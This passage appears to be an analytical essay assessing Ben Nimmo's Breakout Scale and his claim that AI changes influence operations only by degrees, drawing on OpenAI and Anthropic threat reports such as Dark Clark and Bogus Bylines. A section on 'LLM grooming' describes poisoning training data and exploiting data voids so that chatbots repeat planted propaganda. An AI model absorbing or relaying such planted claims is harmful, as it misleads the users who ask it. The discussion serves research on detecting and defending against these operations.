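Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration" to use alongside the Breakout Scale. The case is a good reason to want such a framework, but weak evidence that the method works, because an account can reply to thousands of people without befriending or persuading any of them. Anthropic kept using the scale, and in 2026 called it widely accepted by researchers in the industry. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) uses similar language, saying of an operation about American data centres that there was "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

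*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, takes up Anthropic's call. It accepts that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral, but proposes a framework for a wider range. It would also account for conversations between individuals and AI, integration into communities, and "information inherent to models", which presumably means claims a model has absorbed and may repeat to users.

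Nimmo could account for part of this without abandoning his approach. Investigators can often see how long an inauthentic account has belonged to a group, whether real members reply to it, and whether they defend it when someone calls it fake. They could record this alongside the number of communities reached. But the approach doesn't fit private conversations with a chatbot, which leave no public trail from one community to another, or a false claim inside a model, which might reach millions of people one at a time without anyone sharing a post.

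*Towards A New Toolkit* says its framework can accurately measure the impact of operations that the Breakout Scale handles badly. That is a bold claim, given how little impact measurement has been done so far. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports about generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off lab experiments on narrow topics.

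Nimmo contributed to this Carnegie paper in a personal capacity. It grew out of a workshop with sixteen participants, and argues that researchers must settle four things before they can measure what AI has changed:

- how they will reliably detect AI-generated content;
- what the situation was before, as a baseline for comparison;
- whether they are studying a fairly controlled system, such as a hospital, or a sprawling one, such as a democracy;
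- what else could have caused the change, and how to account for it.

The effect of false information about polling places is one of the easier political effects to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they had planned to vote, what they had read and whether it sent them to the right place. They could then estimate how many would have voted with correct information. A gradual change of opinion would be much harder to trace to months of friendly replies from a persona, because people also talk to their families, watch the news and notice prices.

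Researchers also lack a good baseline for influence operations. Lai and colleagues point out that most work on these operations consists of unsystematic case studies, which makes it hard to say whether AI has made the operations worse. Breakout ratings could help fill this gap if different investigators applied the categories in the same way. EU DisinfoLab found that only the Breakout Scale and its own Impact-Risk Index, which is for individual hoaxes, give clear guidance on how to measure impact.

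Anthropic's 2026 ratings don't always match Nimmo's definitions. The company gave a Three to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms. But the operator targeted rural supporters of one party, the Awami League, and Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience. Under Nimmo's definitions, the operation should be a Two because there is no evidence that it reached a second community.

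An operation that Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials also got a Three, for "running across several social media platforms", though that alone merits only a Two. Its operator had ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in one place that the testimony was delivered in a live session, and in another that it can't confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience.

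Anthropic gave a Russian operation in the Central African Republic a Four, partly because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. According to the research project All Eyes On Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded that station. The Iranian exiles' operation got only a Two, although their outlets include broadcast television and satellite radio. Local news outlets in the Central African Republic also carried the Russian material, which may justify the difference. But Nimmo's 2022 definitions leave unclear whether a broadcast counts as a breakout into mainstream media when the operation's own backers set up the station.

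## What he says AI changes, and how far OpenAI's cases bear him out

Nimmo thinks AI is changing influence operations by degrees. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, he called the change "evolution rather than revolution", because operators tend to fit AI into the way they already work. His argument has four steps:

- An operation needs distribution, meaning a way to put its content in front of people, as well as the content itself.
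- AI supplies content and saves labour.
- AI therefore doesn't widen an operation's reach by itself.
- The operations found so far bear this out, because they reached few people.

He was already stressing distribution in May 2024, when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said that operators who can generate content but can't get it to people in a credible way are "going to struggle getting it across". According to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), he acknowledged that AI helped operators write faster and with fewer language errors, but said the hardest part was still getting the content into the mainstream.

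The need for distribution is hard to dispute. Secondary Infektion's operators published for six years without AI, and almost nobody read them. Nimmo's argument is weaker where it treats content and distribution as separate. Editors choose articles partly for how well they are written, so better writing can win an operation an audience. Operators who save money on writers can also use it to buy advertising or accounts that already have followers.

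### The five operations of May 2024

OpenAI had disrupted five operations in the three months before its first report.

| Operation | Who ran it | What the operators used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | People in Russia | Short political comments for Telegram, and fixing the code of a Telegram bot |
| Doppelganger | People acting for a known Russian operation | Comments in five languages, translated articles, headlines and Facebook posts |
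| Spamouflage | The pro-China network | Research on social media activity, posts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and fixing code for websites and databases |
| International Union of Virtual Media | An Iranian operation | Long articles, headlines and tags for its website |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli company | Articles and comments for social media and its own websites, and biographies for personas |

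None of the five operations rated higher than Category Two on the Breakout Scale. All of them mixed AI-generated text with older material, such as posts written by hand and memes copied from elsewhere. Some operators had the models write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular without attracting real readers.

The Bad Grammar operation is Nimmo's favourite kind of example, because the operators' attempt to hide gave them away. They wanted comments in the voices of invented Americans. One of them pasted ChatGPT's refusal into Telegram, in effect telling readers that an AI language model could not speak as Ethan Goldstein, a 57-year-old Jew. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that this slip revealed the use of AI, the lack of proofreading and the attempted impersonation. He also argues that operators who use AI to remove one set of mistakes often introduce another. That may be true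 of careless operators, but those who proofread are less likely to appear in a threat report.

The low ratings fit Nimmo's argument but are weak evidence for it, because most influence operations reached few people before AI too. It matters more whether AI helped the same operators reach more people than before, and OpenAI said none of the five appeared to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach through its services. OpenAI made this judgement early, only eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. In its report that October, the deception with the greatest social media reach was a hoax about the use of AI that did not itself depend on AI.

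### Operators who used ChatGPT for paperwork

Later cases showed that AI could be useful to an operation without helping it reach anyone. In June 2025 OpenAI published a report, co-written by Nimmo, on a Chinese operation it called Sneer Review. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes how the operators targeted a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write comments criticizing the game, then a long article claiming that it had faced a widespread backlash.

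The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review that described in detail how they had set up and run the operation. This may have saved them some time, but it also gave investigators an inside account of the operation. OpenAI compared the review with the network's behaviour on social media and found a close match.

The status reports in the "cyber special operations" case of February 2026 were similar paperwork on a larger scale. If the hundreds of staff in the reports were real, AI had not replaced the people doing the work, which supports Nimmo's view. But OpenAI saw mainly what one user brought to ChatGPT, and it cited the case as a sign that operators may use more than one company's models. The staff could therefore have relied on AI far more than OpenAI's records showed.

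### A Category Five and a Category Four

OpenAI's cases in the second half of 2026 reached further. Nimmo's part in them is unclear, because OpenAI signed the August report as a company, and NPR, CyberScoop and The Record do not mention him in their accounts of the October report. The cases are a test of his argument, but he can't be credited with the findings.

The August case was a Russian operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also judged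 its reach modest. The institute disputed Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian operation, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. Its operators used a persona called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they hired and paid local researchers under this name and that the centre published more than 60 articles. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

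The rating came from a different part of the operation. In their internal reports, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. NPR reports that OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case because a political figure had responded in public.

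This hardly counts against Nimmo. The story spread because the operators deceived schools, a real event followed, and Poles and Ukrainians already had a painful history to argue about. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Local staff produced most of the research centre's original content. OpenAI compared the centre to a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

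AI-generated fakes were a small part of the operators' work, but they could have had a large effect. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. If ChatGPT wrote that script, a few minutes of AI use had more effect than many internal reports, though a competent Spanish speaker could also have written it.

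Bogus Bylines is a harder case for Nimmo. Its operators invented seven authors, presented them as journalists from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and prepare pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published the articles, almost 100 in all, starting in July 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they appeared more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information about the account placed it in Iran.

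The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles had a much better chance of finding readers because they appeared in outlets with their own audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The contrast supports Nimmo's claim that distribution matters, and also shows how AI can help an operation get it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier.

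Linvill is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without an editor's review, so the operators did not need fluent English to get past an editor. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is better evidence because it published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Even so, Johnson found that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Iranian operators had also got an invented story into Reuters years before ChatGPT, and Russia's troll farm had once hired native-language writers. AI made convincing prose cheaper for people who might otherwise have had to pay writers.

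OpenAI had seen something similar in February 2025, when a Chinese operation used ChatGPT to produce articles that ran on news websites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, often on the same day. OpenAI thought some of these placements might have been paid for, since one article carried a "sponsored" label. Payment can get an article published however well or badly it is written, so this case is weaker evidence of what AI added.

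OpenAI concluded that the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This still describes how the operators worked well. But Nimmo can no longer rely on the claim that the operations found so far reached few people, and his argument needs to allow for AI helping an operation gain distribution.

### "LLM grooming" and data voids

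Chatbots could also distribute an operation's messages directly. "LLM grooming" is the attempt to influence what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn. An operation might publish thousands of pages that few people will visit, hoping that an AI company will train a model on them.

Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that the term is new but the idea belongs to an older field of research on data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from. He thinks people often confuse propaganda that a model absorbed in training with propaganda that a chatbot found online while answering. A model's training data stops at a cutoff date, and anything later has to come from outside the model, usually through a web search. Citing a misleading page found that way doesn't show that anyone trained the model on it.

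He puts more of the blame on data voids, subjects with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever an operation has planted. Operators exploited these during the Syrian civil war, long before chatbots. Nimmo pointed to a peer-reviewed study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, which found that four chatbots only occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and that data voids were the likely reason when they did. In his experience, he said, ChatGPT cites credible sources such as EUvsDisinfo far more often than it cites covert operations, which is reassuring but anecdotal.

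Publishing reliable material can fill a data void, but if the problem is in the training data, the AI company needs to filter that data better. Researchers can partly test which problem they have by switching off web search and asking the same question again. The two are connected, though, because a page a chatbot finds through web search today could be in a later model's training data. Nimmo would not give details of how OpenAI filters out propaganda before training.

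Data voids also complicate his argument about distribution. He told EUvsDisinfo that a convincing AI-written article without a distribution network "reaches no one". If a chatbot finds that article in a search and repeats its claims to someone who asks about the subject, the operation has reached a reader without building a network.

### What AI does for investigators

Nimmo is more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for investigators. Earlier in his career he spent hours counting an account's posts by type and language. He told EUvsDisinfo that AI now does the same analyses roughly 100 times faster, with people checking the results. OpenAI said in May 2024 that its own AI-powered tools had let it complete the investigations in its first report in days instead of weeks or months.

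Neither estimate comes with enough detail for outsiders to check it. The two are compatible because making the counting 100 times faster doesn't make a whole investigation 100 times faster. Someone still has to find the first clue and decide whether the evidence points to a government, a contractor or an opinionated private citizen. AI could even make mistaken attribution worse if investigators used it to collect suspicious traits faster than they could test innocent explanations for them. DFRLab made its mistake over @Ian56789 because it did too little of this testing.

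Nimmo thinks the biggest change of the past decade is that many more people investigate influence operations. Very few people did this work in 2014. Now many teams do, including some at AI companies, and they can share evidence.

### What one company can see, and what it wants

Much of the evidence for Nimmo's view comes from misuse OpenAI detected on its own service. Axios raised this as a problem in 2024 because operators could be using other companies' models or open-source ones, which people can run on their own computers. Lautman reports that All Eyes On Wagner later found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of Wagner's, had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI found possible links between Politology and Dark Clark but could not establish that the same organisation was behind both.

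Undetected operations might be more successful than the ones OpenAI catches. This is less likely for operations that reach the mainstream, because journalists, platforms and fact-checkers are also looking for those. It is a more serious problem for persuasion in private messages or small groups, where an operation could succeed without them noticing, and OpenAI's reports can't show how common that is.

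Linvill's objection that Nimmo has incentives to play down the impact also applies to Nimmo's argument about distribution, since a company that sells AI benefits if people think its product adds little to propaganda. But Nimmo held that distribution was essential before he joined OpenAI, and built the Breakout Scale around it in 2020. OpenAI also published the two high ratings of October 2026, which gave its critics better evidence. However, the ratings concern reach, and a company could be candid about an operation's reach while understating how much its product contributed. Linvill's account of the Iranian case attributes more to AI than OpenAI's remark about easier workflows does.

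OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) covers ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users prompted in Chinese and asked for posts criticising American data centres. The users posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the operation's importance. It needs data centres to run its models and wants more of them, so it stands to gain if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing.

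Nimmo has said that the operation joined a genuine domestic debate, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. On this evidence, we can learn almost nothing from the operation about why Americans object to data centres, and politicians who cite it to dismiss local opponents are misusing it. Sceptics can still fairly complain about the emphasis, because the title of OpenAI's summary, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), might suggest a much larger effort to a casual reader. But OpenAI had been publishing cases with hardly any audience since 2024, so this one was not an exception.

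The same June report described a second Chinese operation that spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated it Category One, the lowest, because the activity stayed on X and most of the posts got little or no response. The company still wrote that an operation targeting OpenAI "should raise concerns". OpenAI had a stake in both June cases, and neither report names Nimmo as an author, so it would help if outside researchers examined the accounts themselves.
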